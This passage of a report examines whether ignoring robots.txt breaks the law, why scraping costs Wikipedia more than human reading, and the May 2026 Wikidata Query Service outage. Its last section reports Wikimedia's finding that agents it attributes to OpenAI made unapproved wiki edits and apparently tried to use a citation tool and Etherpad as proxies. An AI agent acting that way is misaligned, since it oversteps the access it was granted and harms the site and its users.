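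The two courts differ partly because Reddit described its agreements in more detail than Google had in its first complaint. But Google cited its Reddit licence in its second complaint, and Gonzalez Rogers still did not accept that the licence showed the owners' authority. Appeals courts may have to settle the disagreement.

Ordinary publishers have better legal prospects than Google's court losses suggest. A newspaper usually owns its articles or has clear rights in them, so it could authorise its own anti-bot system. Gonzalez Rogers also held that a system doesn't have to be aimed specifically at copyrighted material, according to Search Engine Journal. A challenge page that stops scrapers in general might therefore qualify, even though a disallow rule does not.

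### Terms of use

A site's terms of use can forbid scraping or require bots to follow robots.txt. To sue for breach of contract, the owner has to show that the bot's operator agreed to those terms. A click on an "I agree" button usually proves agreement. A link at the foot of the page is much weaker evidence, and in Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble (2014) a federal appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms behind such a link because he had no clear notice of them. Sending the terms to the operator strengthens the owner's case, because the operator then can't easily claim ignorance if it keeps crawling.

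A second obstacle is that the Copyright Act overrides, or preempts, state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. A contract claim survives only if it contains an extra element, such as a promise about how a visitor may use the site's servers.

Reddit's suit against Anthropic is testing whether ignoring robots.txt breaks the law. Reddit sued in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that Anthropic had scraped users' posts to train Claude. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) puts the number of alleged bot visits at 100,000. Reddit made five claims under state law, including breach of contract, and none for copyright infringement. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, said that copyright claims are harder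 to prove and that state law gives platforms more ways to protect their data.

Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright. Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court on 30 March 2026. She found that each claim required an element that a copyright claim doesn't, as Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026) explains. She also found that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic. Her ruling decided which court should hear the case, but not whether Anthropic broke the agreement.

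Anthropic has since raised the same objection in the state court. Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, reported that Kahn seemed receptive to Reddit's argument about its users' privacy but gave no sign of how he would rule.

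In X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), however, a federal judge in California held that copyright law preempted X's contract claims over the scraping of public posts. Judges also disagree about unjust enrichment, a claim that a company has unfairly profited at someone else's expense. Thompson thought that bypassing technical safeguards made such a claim different from a copyright claim. Engelmayer disagreed and dismissed Reddit's unjust enrichment claim in New York. Stein also dismissed Ziff Davis's claim, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

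robots.txt matters most directly in Reddit's claim of unfair competition. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) explains that this claim rests partly on an allegation that Anthropic publicly said it honoured robots.txt while ignoring it on Reddit. If that argument succeeds, a company's published crawler policy could become a promise with legal consequences. It would also create an awkward incentive, because a company that promises nothing about its bots can't break its word.

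### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits access to a computer "without authorization". In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the Act by misusing a database he was entitled to open. The Court described the question as whether the gates are up or down, meaning whether a person may enter a system or part of it at all.

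The analytics company hiQ Labs kept scraping public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop and took technical steps to block it. In hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn (2022), the federal appeals court for the western states decided that this probably was not access without authorization, because anyone could view the profiles without a password. Later that year, however, a trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

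A robots.txt rule is a weaker barrier than the ones LinkedIn used. Goldman thinks Stein's comparison of the file to a lawn sign casts some doubt on treating it as a gate, and expects scrapers to cite the comparison. No higher court has decided the point. A site owner who sues under the Act usually also has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. This is probably the easier part for a large site, which can count the hours its engineers spent responding.

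The Act also covers intentional damage to a computer, and its definition of damage includes making a system or its data less available. An attack meant to knock a site offline fits this provision well, but a scraper that slows a site down while collecting pages fits less well, since its operator would prefer the site to keep working.

### Trespass to chattels

Trespass to chattels is an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property, and American courts have extended it to servers. The claim depends on harm to the equipment, regardless of who owns the text.

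The leading Californian case is Intel v. Hamidi (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former employee, sent emails criticising Intel to thousands of its staff. The emails annoyed the company and wasted its employees' time, but they did not damage its computers or slow them down. The California Supreme Court ruled for Hamidi, holding that trespass to chattels requires actual or threatened harm to the property or its functioning.

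Three years earlier, in eBay v. Bidder's Edge, a federal judge had ordered an auction-comparison site to stop crawling eBay. Its bot made about 100,000 requests a day, no more than about 1.5% of eBay's traffic. The judge worried that if he allowed this crawler, others would follow and together they could overwhelm the site. Many websites are in that situation today, but Hamidi makes the argument harder to win in California, where a claimant now needs evidence that its servers have been harmed or are likely to be.

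Reddit's suit against Anthropic also includes a trespass claim, which Thompson found that copyright law did not preempt. If the case reaches trial, it may show how much extra traffic from an AI crawler counts as harm. The robots.txt file would serve only as supporting evidence that the crawler's visits were unwelcome.

### The European opt-out

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that right. Text and data mining means analysing material automatically to find patterns. For material online, the directive gives "machine-readable means" as an appropriate way to reserve the right. If the reservation is valid, a company needs a licence or another exception to mine the work.

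Article 3 contains a separate exception for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions doing scientific research. Rightsholders can't opt out of that one.

German courts have considered what "machine-readable" means in a case that the photographer Robert Kneschke brought against LAION, a nonprofit that compiled a huge public dataset for training image models. LAION had downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from an agency whose terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated downloading. In September 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION under the research exception. It also suggested that ordinary language might count as machine-readable, because AI systems can now understand it.

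An appeals court in Hamburg upheld the result in December 2025 but was stricter about what counts as a valid reservation of rights. LAION had downloaded the picture in 2021, and Kneschke had not shown that software at the time could reliably read a reservation written in a website's terms of use and act on it. The court allowed a further appeal to Germany's highest civil court. Until that court rules, a rightsholder is safer stating the reservation in a standard format than in the terms of use.

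robots.txt is the obvious candidate, but a rule for one bot may not reserve rights against everyone. In 2024 an Amsterdam court rejected a reservation by the publisher DPG Media because its robots.txt named several AI bots and not the one operated by the company it was suing. Nor can freelancers reserve their rights in the robots.txt of a site that someone else runs.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to identify and respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. The duty covers models sold in the EU wherever the provider trained them. The European Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so copyright holders such as photographers are no longer the only ones who can act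 against a company that ignores opt-outs.

Companies can show that they meet this duty by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories commit to "employ web crawlers that read and follow instructions" in the format of RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard (Keller, 2026, *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which does not contain this commitment. ByteDance was not on the first list of signatories. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the AI Act but can show that they do in another way.

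The promise covers crawling for text and data mining and model training. It probably doesn't cover user-triggered fetchers, which have the worst record of complying with robots.txt.

At the end of 2025 the Commission was consulting on which other formats should count as valid opt-outs, and the AIPREF vocabulary could become one of them. Some participants in the AIPREF group feared that Europe would give legal force to whatever they wrote, because the Code also covers later versions of RFC 9309. Keller, who helps edit the vocabulary draft, thinks they misread the Code, because the draft is not a new version of RFC 9309.

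### Why Wikipedia fits these routes badly

Wikipedia's text is available under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, change and sell it. Users have to give credit and release their adaptations under the same terms, a condition called share-alike. The copyright belongs to the volunteers who write the articles, not to the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the servers.

A European reservation would therefore achieve little. It removes a legal exception, but an AI company could still rely on the licence. The company might then have to meet its credit and share-alike conditions, which some contributors would welcome, although courts have not settled how those conditions apply to a trained model. Neither condition would reduce the number of requests. Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, does not impose these conditions, because its contributors waive their rights in the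 data.

The DMCA is also a poor fit. Like Google, Wikimedia would have difficulty showing that the copyright owners had authorised its anti-bot measures. The current version of the licence makes this harder, because contributors agree not to stop anyone from bypassing technical restrictions to use the material as the licence allows.

But the licence covers the text, not the servers. A company may have every right to copy an article and still have no right to request pages so fast that other people can't read them. Wikimedia's complaint is about this load, so its better options are contract, computer-access law and trespass:

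| Route | What Wikimedia would have to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | the operator accepted the terms, broke their ban on disruptive automated use, and caused a loss | scrapers can read every article without an account or a click |
| Computer-access law: entry | the bot got through a closed gate and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year | the pages are public, so a block may not count as a gate |
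| Computer-access law: damage | the operator intentionally made the servers less available | most scrapers want the content and have no wish to disrupt the site |
| Trespass to chattels | the requests harmed the servers' functioning or threatened to | each scraper may cause only a small part of the load |

Trespass looks like the best fit for Wikimedia. Its terms are governed by California law, so Hamidi would probably control the claim, and a measurable slowdown or an outage is the kind of harm that was missing in that case. Preemption should be less of a problem than it is for Reddit, because Wikimedia would object to the requests and not to the copying.

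Dividing responsibility would be harder. Suppose 50 unrelated scrapers each add 1% to a site's normal load. Together they raise it by half, which might overload the site at busy times, but each operator could say that its own bot made no noticeable difference. The site's owner could answer that defence with the eBay ruling, but that ruling came before Hamidi.

Every legal claim also requires a defendant who can be identified. Server logs can link a crawler that identifies itself to its operator, but a scraper that sends its requests through thousands of home connections may leave nobody to sue. Wikimedia could ask a court to order internet providers or proxy companies to reveal their customers, but this would cost donors' money and might not identify the people responsible.

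### Should robots.txt be binding?

The main argument for making robots.txt binding is that it would make the law more certain. Site owners who want a legal remedy now have to prove that a contract existed, that a bot got past a technical barrier, or that it damaged a server, and few small sites can afford to try. A bot can check robots.txt automatically before it fetches anything, so compliance would take operators little effort. Companies that already comply would no longer lose out to rivals that take the same pages without permission. Google appealed to a similar principle when it sued SerpApi. DeLaine Prado (2025), in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, wrote that SerpApi was overriding decisions that belong to websites and rightsholders.

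One argument against making robots.txt legally binding is that site owners can disallow any address on their sites, including pages of plain facts or texts long out of copyright. A binding rule would therefore give them control that copyright law deliberately withholds. A company could stop an archive from preserving a page that it later wanted to deny having published, and a platform could keep out researchers studying how it treats its users.

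New search engines would suffer too. Many site owners admit Googlebot because they depend on Google for visitors, but they have no such reason to admit an unfamiliar crawler. Techdirt's *Google Built Its Empire Scraping The Web* (2025) objects that Google is trying to deny others the method it used to build its own business. Buying the data from Google would also be difficult. Novaknown reports that Google's Custom Search interface is closed to new customers and will shut down on 1 January 2027, and that only selected partners can access its full web search. Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) sees the same danger in Reddit's case, as part of a wider effort to charge for access to public pages. SerpApi (2026) also presents its July victory as a defence of the open internet, though its business depends on this access.

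These objections are strong against a law that would make every disallow rule binding on every bot, but weaker against the European approach, which ties the opt-out to copyright and protects scientific research by universities and heritage institutions. Europe's rules still do little to help a new commercial search engine that site owners haven't thought to allow.

Even a legally binding robots.txt would leave much of Wikimedia's problem unsolved. Wikimedia wants people and programs to read its pages, but mostly needs the programs to request them more slowly. RFC 9309 has no rule for limiting the rate of requests, so a scraper could overload the servers while requesting only addresses that the file allows.

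## Why scraping costs Wikipedia more than reading does

A crawler's request for a Wikipedia article can take much more work to answer than a reader's, even if the two look alike in a server log. People mostly request articles that others have just read, and if one of those readers was nearby, Wikimedia can send a copy it already has. Crawlers request everything, including articles that nobody has opened for months, which a server on another continent may have to put together again.

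### How a page reaches the reader

The Wikimedia Foundation owns a little over 2,200 servers, according to *Running Wikipedia on Bare Metal*, a talk by one of the engineers who keep the sites running (Mouzeli, 2026). Two core data centres in the United States hold all the data. Five smaller centres around the world hold only caches, or stores of ready-made copies. Together, the seven centres deliver about 25 billion page views a month.

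When a reader opens an article, a cache server in a nearby data centre looks for a copy in its memory and then on disk. Memory is fast but small, and every cache server in a centre is likely to hold the same popular pages in it, according to Wikimedia Foundation's *CDN*. The centre divides the larger disk store among its servers. If neither memory nor disk has a copy, the request goes to a core data centre, where MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, builds the page from pieces it saved earlier or, failing that, from the databases. The finished page goes back to the reader, and the cache keeps a copy for the next person. In one example from conference slides by Mouzeli (2025), the copy was about 17 hours old and the server had already used it dozens of times.

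Caches serve more than 90% of Wikimedia's requests because people tend to request the same content. Mouzeli said that, as a rule of thumb, a site's most popular item gets about twice as many requests as the second most popular, and a fifth of the content gets most of the traffic.

If 10,000 people in one region read about a new film on the same evening, a core data centre builds the article once and caches deliver the other 9,999 copies. If a crawler instead fetches 10,000 articles that nobody in the region has opened recently, the core data centre has to handle all 10,000 requests, even though both cases count as 10,000 page views.

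Crawlers also follow links that few readers click. Each old version of an article has its own address, and so does each size of an image. An example in the Wikimedia Foundation's technical documentation shows that the address of a small copy of a photograph includes its width in pixels, so a stored copy 640 pixels wide doesn't help with a request for an unusual width. Wikimedia Commons, the Foundation's library of freely licensed media, had 144 million files in April 2025. Mouzeli put the number of stored media objects, including resized copies, at about 2 billion.

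Foundation staff thought that solving this problem by storing everything in every cache would probably cost too much, although they had no exact figure, according to notes from a session for developers in Wikimedia Foundation's *Responsible Use of Infrastructure* (2025). Mouzeli compared it to a pizzeria in Italy that bakes pineapple pizzas every day in case a tourist asks for one. The databases held only about 500 gigabytes of article text, but finished pages take up more space, and each one exists in desktop, mobile and other variants. Editors also change articles constantly, and every change makes the stored copies out of date.

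Other free-knowledge sites have the same difficulty. Museum-digital, a platform on which museums publish their collections, finds it much harder to optimise for scrapers than for people because scrapers try to fetch as many different pages as possible. But museum-digital (2025) rents its servers by time, so the extra requests don't raise its bill. Wikimedia owns its machines, so extra requests don't bring it an immediate computing bill either. Instead, it pays for equipment to keep capacity in reserve, electricity, and the time engineers spend on the problem.

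### The 50%, 65% and 35% figures

The Foundation's best-known figures come from *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, a staff post of 1 April 2025 (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025). It reported that bandwidth for downloading images, video and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. Bots also made up at least 65% of the "most expensive" traffic, meaning requests for content that was not in a cache, but only about 35% of page views.

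While migrating Wikimedia's systems, engineers noticed that only a fraction of the expensive traffic reaching the core data centres came from clients that ran a page's JavaScript, as web browsers do. They looked more closely and concluded that at least 65% of the expensive traffic came from bots.

The two shares together imply how much more a bot's page view costs. Bots account for 65% of the expensive traffic and 35% of the views, and people for the reverse:

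(65 ÷ 35) ÷ (35 ÷ 65) ≈ 3.4

On this estimate, a bot's page view costs about 3.4 times as much as a person's. An example with 1,000 page views makes the reason easier to see. It assumes that the caches answer exactly 90% of them:

| Visitor | Page views | Answered by a cache | Sent to a core data centre | Share sent to the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 650 | 615 | 35 | 5.4% |
| Bots | 350 | 285 | 65 | 18.6% |
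| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 10.0% |

In this example, bots also get most of their pages from a cache. They cost Wikipedia more to serve because their requests miss the cache 3.4 times as often as readers' requests do.

The estimate assumes that cached views cost Wikipedia nothing. If an uncached view costs ten times as much as a cached one, the average bot view in the example costs only 1.8 times as much as the average human view. If an uncached view costs a hundred times as much, the ratio is 3.1. The estimate also assumes that all uncached requests cost the same, although a large video and a short article use different resources.

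The two shares may also describe different traffic. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of slides by Petrillo and Müller from July 2025, explains that the 65% covers bots "using all available access points", while the 35% covers only page views. If some of the expensive requests went through APIs, they shouldn't count towards the cost of a page view, and 3.4 is too high.

Undetected bots could raise or lower the ratio. If bots made 75% of the expensive requests, the ratio would rise to 5.6. If they made 45% of page views, because many of them passed for people, it would fall to 2.3. Only a large error would reverse the finding, since bots' share of page views would have to exceed their share of expensive traffic.

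### The night of the Carter video

When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia article received more than 2.8 million views in a day, which Wikimedia could handle. But many readers also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, the traffic filled a small number of Wikimedia's internet connections, and pages loaded slowly for some readers. Engineers relieved the congestion by rerouting traffic.

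Mueller and colleagues argue that the video alone should not have caused trouble, because Wikimedia keeps spare capacity for sudden public interest. Bots had already taken up part of that capacity. In an invented example, a connection can carry 110 units of traffic and normally carries 40. Bots raise the normal load by half, to 60. A popular video then adds another 60, bringing the total to 120, which is more than the connection can carry. Without the bots, the total would have been 100, which is within the connection's capacity.

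This explanation is plausible, but the published figures don't show how much of the congestion bots caused. The 50% rise is for all media traffic over a period ending in 2025, not for the connections that filled up that December. Since changing routes fixed the problem, other connections must have had spare capacity.

Wikimedia has also come through larger surges. USENIX's *Finding the Capacity to Grieve Once More* reports that its systems handled the traffic after Queen Elizabeth II's death in 2022, before the growth in scraping, without outages. The announcement of Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, after that growth, brought a record 800,000 requests a second, about six times the usual number, and roughly doubled the bandwidth, according to Mouzeli, and the sites stayed up. A doubling of traffic is evidently not enough to cause a slowdown by itself. It also matters which connections the traffic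 uses and whether the requested content is in the caches.

Mouzeli said that bots requesting uncached content have at times filled the links between Wikimedia's own data centres. Readers rarely strain those links, because the nearest cache usually has the page they want.

### Staff time and later measurements

Crawlers also visit sites that Wikimedia runs for its developers, including its bug tracker, its code-review systems and test versions of its wikis. These pages have few readers, so caching presumably helps little. When a crawler slows these sites down, it hinders the people who maintain Wikipedia's software.

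The Foundation had about 40 reliability engineers in 2025, and some of them had to keep finding and blocking crawlers before readers noticed a problem. At the developers' session, staff compared the work to "playing whac-a-mole". Blocks can also affect legitimate users. Petrillo and Müller add that some crawlers ignore robots.txt and get around rate limits, but they don't name or count them, so a compliance rate can't be calculated from their account.

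The Foundation has not published how many hours this takes, but its targets suggest that the work is substantial. *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan* (Datta, 2026), published in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, reports that the Foundation wants its engineers to spend 50% less time fighting scrapers in the year to June 2027. The Foundation also wants enough spare capacity to serve popular media to people without major incidents. Some of its connections lacked that capacity when Carter died.

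Newer traffic figures are harder to find. Petrillo and Müller in July 2025 and Mouzeli in January 2026 both repeated the 50% rise without updating it. The Pew Research Center counted more than 88 billion bot views of Wikipedia in 2025 (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026, *Wikipedia at 25*). Henner, a former chair of the Foundation's board, gives 177 billion page views for the same year, excluding known bots, in an essay also titled *Wikipedia at 25* (2026). If the two counts are comparable, bots made about 33% of all views, close to the Foundation's earlier 35%. The comparison is rough because Pew counted only Wikipedia, while Henner appears to have counted all Wikimedia projects.

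None of these later figures gives the bots' share of expensive traffic, so it is unclear whether the 65% has changed since April 2025.

### How much of the scraping is for AI?

Mueller and colleagues say that the growth in media traffic comes largely from programs that collect Commons images for AI models. The Foundation has published much better evidence that this traffic comes from bots than that the bots work for AI developers.

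A visitor that doesn't run JavaScript is probably a program. This test misses scrapers that use automated browsers, which is one reason to treat the 65% as a minimum. Mouzeli listed other clues, such as the names of browsers that hardly anyone still uses, databases of known crawlers, the reputation of an internet address, and how a program sets up an encrypted connection.

Even with such methods, the Foundation can mistake bots for people on a large scale. In May and June 2025 it saw an unexpected rise in apparently human traffic, much of it from Brazil. Its analysts found that many of the visitors were bots designed to look human and recalculated the figures for March to August. A Foundation representative quoted in *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* declined to explain publicly how the detection works. Keeping the methods secret makes it harder for scrapers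 to adapt but also prevents outsiders from checking the numbers.

Knowing that a visitor is a bot isn't enough to tell why its operator wants the pages. A search company, a university researcher and an AI developer could all run programs that skip JavaScript and request thousands of obscure files. Wikimedia Finland, part of the same movement as Wikipedia, once downloaded all of Commons to run calculations. One of its members told the developers' session that doing this again would take three months and involve about a petabyte of data. In a traffic graph, a project like that could look much like an AI company collecting training images.

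The April post does not break down the traffic by operator or purpose. heise's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* noted at the time that the Foundation had not said who ran the bots and probably could not identify them. At the workshop after the developers' session, one group listed the cause of the 50% rise as a topic still to be researched. Staff did say that the growth came from web scraping and not from APIs, but that does not show what the content was collected for.

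The evidence that AI is a major cause is still fairly strong. The growth began in early 2024, when AI companies were competing for training data, and it was concentrated in media files. Images with descriptions and free licences are valuable for training models that handle pictures. Other publishers and open-source projects reported similar surges.

The Foundation has also been in contact with some of the companies involved. Petrillo and Müller write that big companies don't always know what their own staff are collecting, and that several teams in one company may take the same data. Foundation staff say conversations with at least two or three large commercial operators changed after the April post. InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Foundation named OpenAI, saying its agents had crawled millions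 of pages and might have contributed to a partial failure of Wikidata's query service that May.

These cases show that AI companies are responsible for some of the load, but not how much. Some of the AI traffic may also come from user-triggered fetchers rather than training crawlers. A server has to build an uncached page whoever requests it, so this distinction doesn't change its workload. Where the traffic comes from matters more when the Foundation asks AI companies to help pay, because they could fairly ask which part of it is theirs.

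### Fewer human readers

After the Foundation removed the disguised bots from its 2025 figures, human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. Marshall Miller of the Foundation announced this in a blog post in October 2025. He attributed the fall to people getting information from AI, search engines and social media, according to heise's *Wikipedia: Bot traffic increasingly disguises itself as human*. The Foundation cautions that it can't make exact comparisons between years, because its bot detection has changed.

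Henner doubts that AI summaries are the main cause of the decline. He thinks younger people scroll through short content and rarely search for articles, and that AI has only sped up the decline. He notes that Wikimedia's page views fell from 194 billion in 2016 to 177 billion in 2025, while the number of internet users grew by 83%.

However, Henner's own totals fit a more sudden change. If the 8% fall applied to the whole of 2025, the total for 2024 would have been about 192 billion, almost as high as in 2016. Most of the net loss would then have come in a single year, which is easier to explain by the spread of AI answers than by a slow change of habits. But Henner also cites estimates from the analytics company Similarweb that visits to Wikipedia fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025. Undetected bots in the older counts could be hiding an earlier decline, so the cause remains uncertain.

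Scraping can reduce Wikipedia's readership indirectly, when an AI answer takes the place of a visit. This matters to Wikimedia because its donors and editors come from its readers. Donation banners work only if people see them, and many editors began by noticing a mistake in an article and clicking "edit". The Wikimedia Foundation estimates in its draft plan for 2026–27 that the projects have 1.5 billion readers a month, about 7.7 million donors and about 273,000 editors. That is roughly one donor for every 195 readers and one editor for every 5,500.

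If the numbers of donors and editors fell in proportion to page views, an 8% drop would mean about 616,000 fewer donors and 22,000 fewer editors. The real loss is probably smaller, because the readers most likely to be satisfied by an AI summary are those who only want a date or a name, and they were perhaps never likely to donate or edit.

Henner reports that new editor registrations were already falling, from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, even as the number of edits rose by 37%. He worries that Wikipedia increasingly depends on a small group of experienced volunteers who would be hard to replace. Nearly 90% of visitors have historically come through Google search, and the Foundation considers that traffic to be in long-term decline, so it expects fewer people to find the site by chance. It aims to keep the drop in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December 2026.

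Having fewer readers saves little server capacity. In the example of 1,000 page views, an 8% fall in human views would remove 52 of them, but caches would have served about 49 of those, so the core data centres would send only about three fewer pages. A rise of just over 4% in bot traffic, about 15 more views, would cancel out that saving.

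## OpenAI's agents and the May 2026 Wikidata outage

The Wikimedia Foundation seldom names companies whose bots strain its servers, but it named OpenAI's agents in its statement about the May 2026 Wikidata outage. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps and chooses which websites and tools to use. Engineers recorded how the service failed but did not name an operator, so the link to OpenAI depends on the Foundation's later investigation.

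### Why one query can cost more than a page view

Wikidata is a free database of facts that volunteers edit, as they do Wikipedia. Each entry describes a person, place or other thing in short statements, such as a date of birth. Malyshev et al. (2018) counted more than 400 million statements about more than 45 million entities, along with over 60 million links to Wikipedia articles.

The Wikidata Query Service lets anyone search these statements using a query language called SPARQL. Researchers, librarians and developers use it for questions that no single page answers. To find every bridge whose designer was born in the town where it stands, for example, the database has to find all the bridges, look up each one's location, designer and designer's birthplace, and keep those where the location and birthplace match. With 100,000 bridges, that takes roughly 300,000 lookups.

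Other queries are just as short but take far more computation, such as a query for every pair of people born on the same day. If the database holds 2,000 people for a given date, that date alone produces about two million pairs. A cache helps little, because it can reuse a result only when someone sends the same query again. The service cuts off queries that run too long, but the computing time already spent on them is wasted.

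The service also has to keep up with edits to Wikidata. A program called the updater sends each change to the query servers, and the delay before a change arrives is called the lag. When the lag passes ten minutes, users may get slow answers or errors, and Wikidata signals editing bots to slow down, according to *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025) on Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation's public bug tracker.

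### What failed between 7 and 11 May

Engineers recorded the failure in another Wikimedia Phabricator task, *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026). The start and end times below come from the later incident report, as summarised in Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 7 May, 15:10 | the outage begins |
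| 7 May, 17:00 | lag exceeds the Foundation's target across the Virginia data centre |
| Friday 8 May, 09:44 | engineers take the main query servers in Virginia out of use so they can catch up |
| 8 May, 10:51 | the servers return to use |
| 9 and 10 May | the outage continues despite strict rate limits |
| Monday 11 May | engineers find a scraper they had missed and limit it |
| 11 May, 13:50 | the outage ends |

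Scrapers sent so many queries that Blazegraph, the database program behind the search service, began to time out for many users. Blazegraph also has a safeguard that rejects requests from any client that puts too much load on it, and this safeguard rejected requests from the Foundation's own updater. The servers therefore stopped receiving changes, and lag grew. The high lag triggered another protection on Wikidata itself, which slowed requests to the main database that people edit.

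This explains why limiting the first scrapers didn't end the trouble. Fewer queries timed out, but lag kept rising throughout the Virginia data centre, while the Dallas one was unaffected. On Friday an engineer had a simple patch that would let the updater through, but didn't install it, because the weekend was about to start and they hadn't thought through the side effects. The patch would have kept the data fresher but would not have removed the scrapers' queries.

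Engineers missed the remaining scraper because they had based their limits on a sample of one in every 128 requests to all Wikimedia sites. They found it on Monday by examining the query service's own logs. After they limited it, timeouts returned to their usual level, and fewer than 5% of queries were failing when they wrote their summary.

A sample like that works well for finding bots that send a great many requests, but a query service can fail under far fewer requests if each takes a lot of computing. At Wikimedia's usual traffic, a scraper sending 1,280 queries an hour would account for about ten of the roughly 3.7 million entries sampled in that hour. Even an engineer who looked only at query service entries might mistake those ten for light use. The engineers did not publish the scraper's request rate, so this is only one possible reason they missed it.

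At the peak of the incident, which lasted almost 95 hours, half of all outside requests timed out and six servers gave answers from data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's summary of the incident report. The old data may have done more harm to some users than the timeouts, because an outdated answer is harder to notice than a failed query.

The incident report, the engineers' task and the Foundation's October statement all describe the same outage, which lasted from 7 to 11 May, although the report has 13 May in its title. The task links to the report for more information about that outage, and Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, connects the report to the "partial outage" in the October statement.

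### A service with known weaknesses

The query service was already in poor condition. Novaknown quotes Foundation documents that describe the service's database as increasingly unstable in April 2025 and the service as operationally fragile in May 2026. Nobody has maintained the database, Blazegraph, since 2018. The Foundation plans to replace it by summer 2027, according to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper.

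Engineers had also seen both parts of the May failure before. In August 2017 the service throttled an older version of the updater, which stopped sending changes. A developer commented on Wikimedia Phabricator (2017) that updates "should definitely be excluded" from throttling. In November 2025 lag rose sharply in both American data centres. The usual monitoring tools showed no obvious abuse, so engineers turned to the service's own logs, as they would again in May 2026.

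Scrapers took the service down completely in January 2026. An engineer hurriedly imposed a block that also shut out a user whose program made two requests an hour. The Foundation later lifted the May limits, which had also affected legitimate users.

Weaknesses in the service also matter when dividing responsibility, though they don't excuse the scrapers. A sturdier service might have survived the same queries, and exempting the updater from throttling would have kept the servers' data more current. The engineers' follow-up work included that exemption and better tools for reading logs during an incident.

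### What the Foundation reported in October

Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, published its findings in a statement on 5 October. Her team had started investigating after reports that OpenAI's agents were misusing other websites. The statement, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026), attributes three kinds of activity to agents that the Foundation believes OpenAI ran.

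The agents' largest activity was automated reading. They made millions of requests to Wikimedia's public APIs and crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service. The Wikimedia Foundation concluded that this traffic "may have contributed to a partial outage" in May.

The agents also edited Wikimedia's wikis. Almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes, practice areas that general readers don't normally see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, and the Foundation thinks these were attempts to turn the tool into a proxy, which fetches data from other sites for someone else. Wikipedia allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and the community approves, but nobody had sought approval for these agents.

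Other agents tried and failed to use Etherpad, a shared note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts, as a proxy in the same way. Some wrote notes there about their tasks, though the Foundation saw no sign that they used the notes to coordinate. It also found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

OpenAI did not answer Greig's request for comment. It then told Reuters that it appreciated the Foundation's "detailed findings" and was working with it to analyse the activity, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026). Spokesperson Drew Pusateri promised to share relevant information as the work progressed. In its reply, OpenAI neither accepted nor disputed that its agents played a part in the outage.

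### How strong the link to the outage is

The engineers' records establish that scrapers overloaded the query service and that limiting one last scraper brought timeouts back to normal, but they do not show who ran any of the scrapers. The incident report lists "aggressive web scrapers" as the cause without naming OpenAI, and by early October the Foundation had not said whether the scraper missing from the sample was one of OpenAI's agents.

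The most important gap is who ran that scraper. If OpenAI did, its agents probably kept the outage going through the weekend. If someone else did, OpenAI's agents may have been among the scrapers that engineers limited earlier, or they may have sent most of their queries in other weeks.

An outsider can't judge how much the agents contributed to the outage from the reported total alone. If "hundreds of thousands" means 300,000 queries, spreading them evenly over six months gives about 70 an hour, which should be manageable unless the queries were unusually complex. If the agents sent all of them during the outage, the rate would be almost 3,200 an hour. An outsider would also need to know when the queries were sent and have some measure of how hard each one was to answer.

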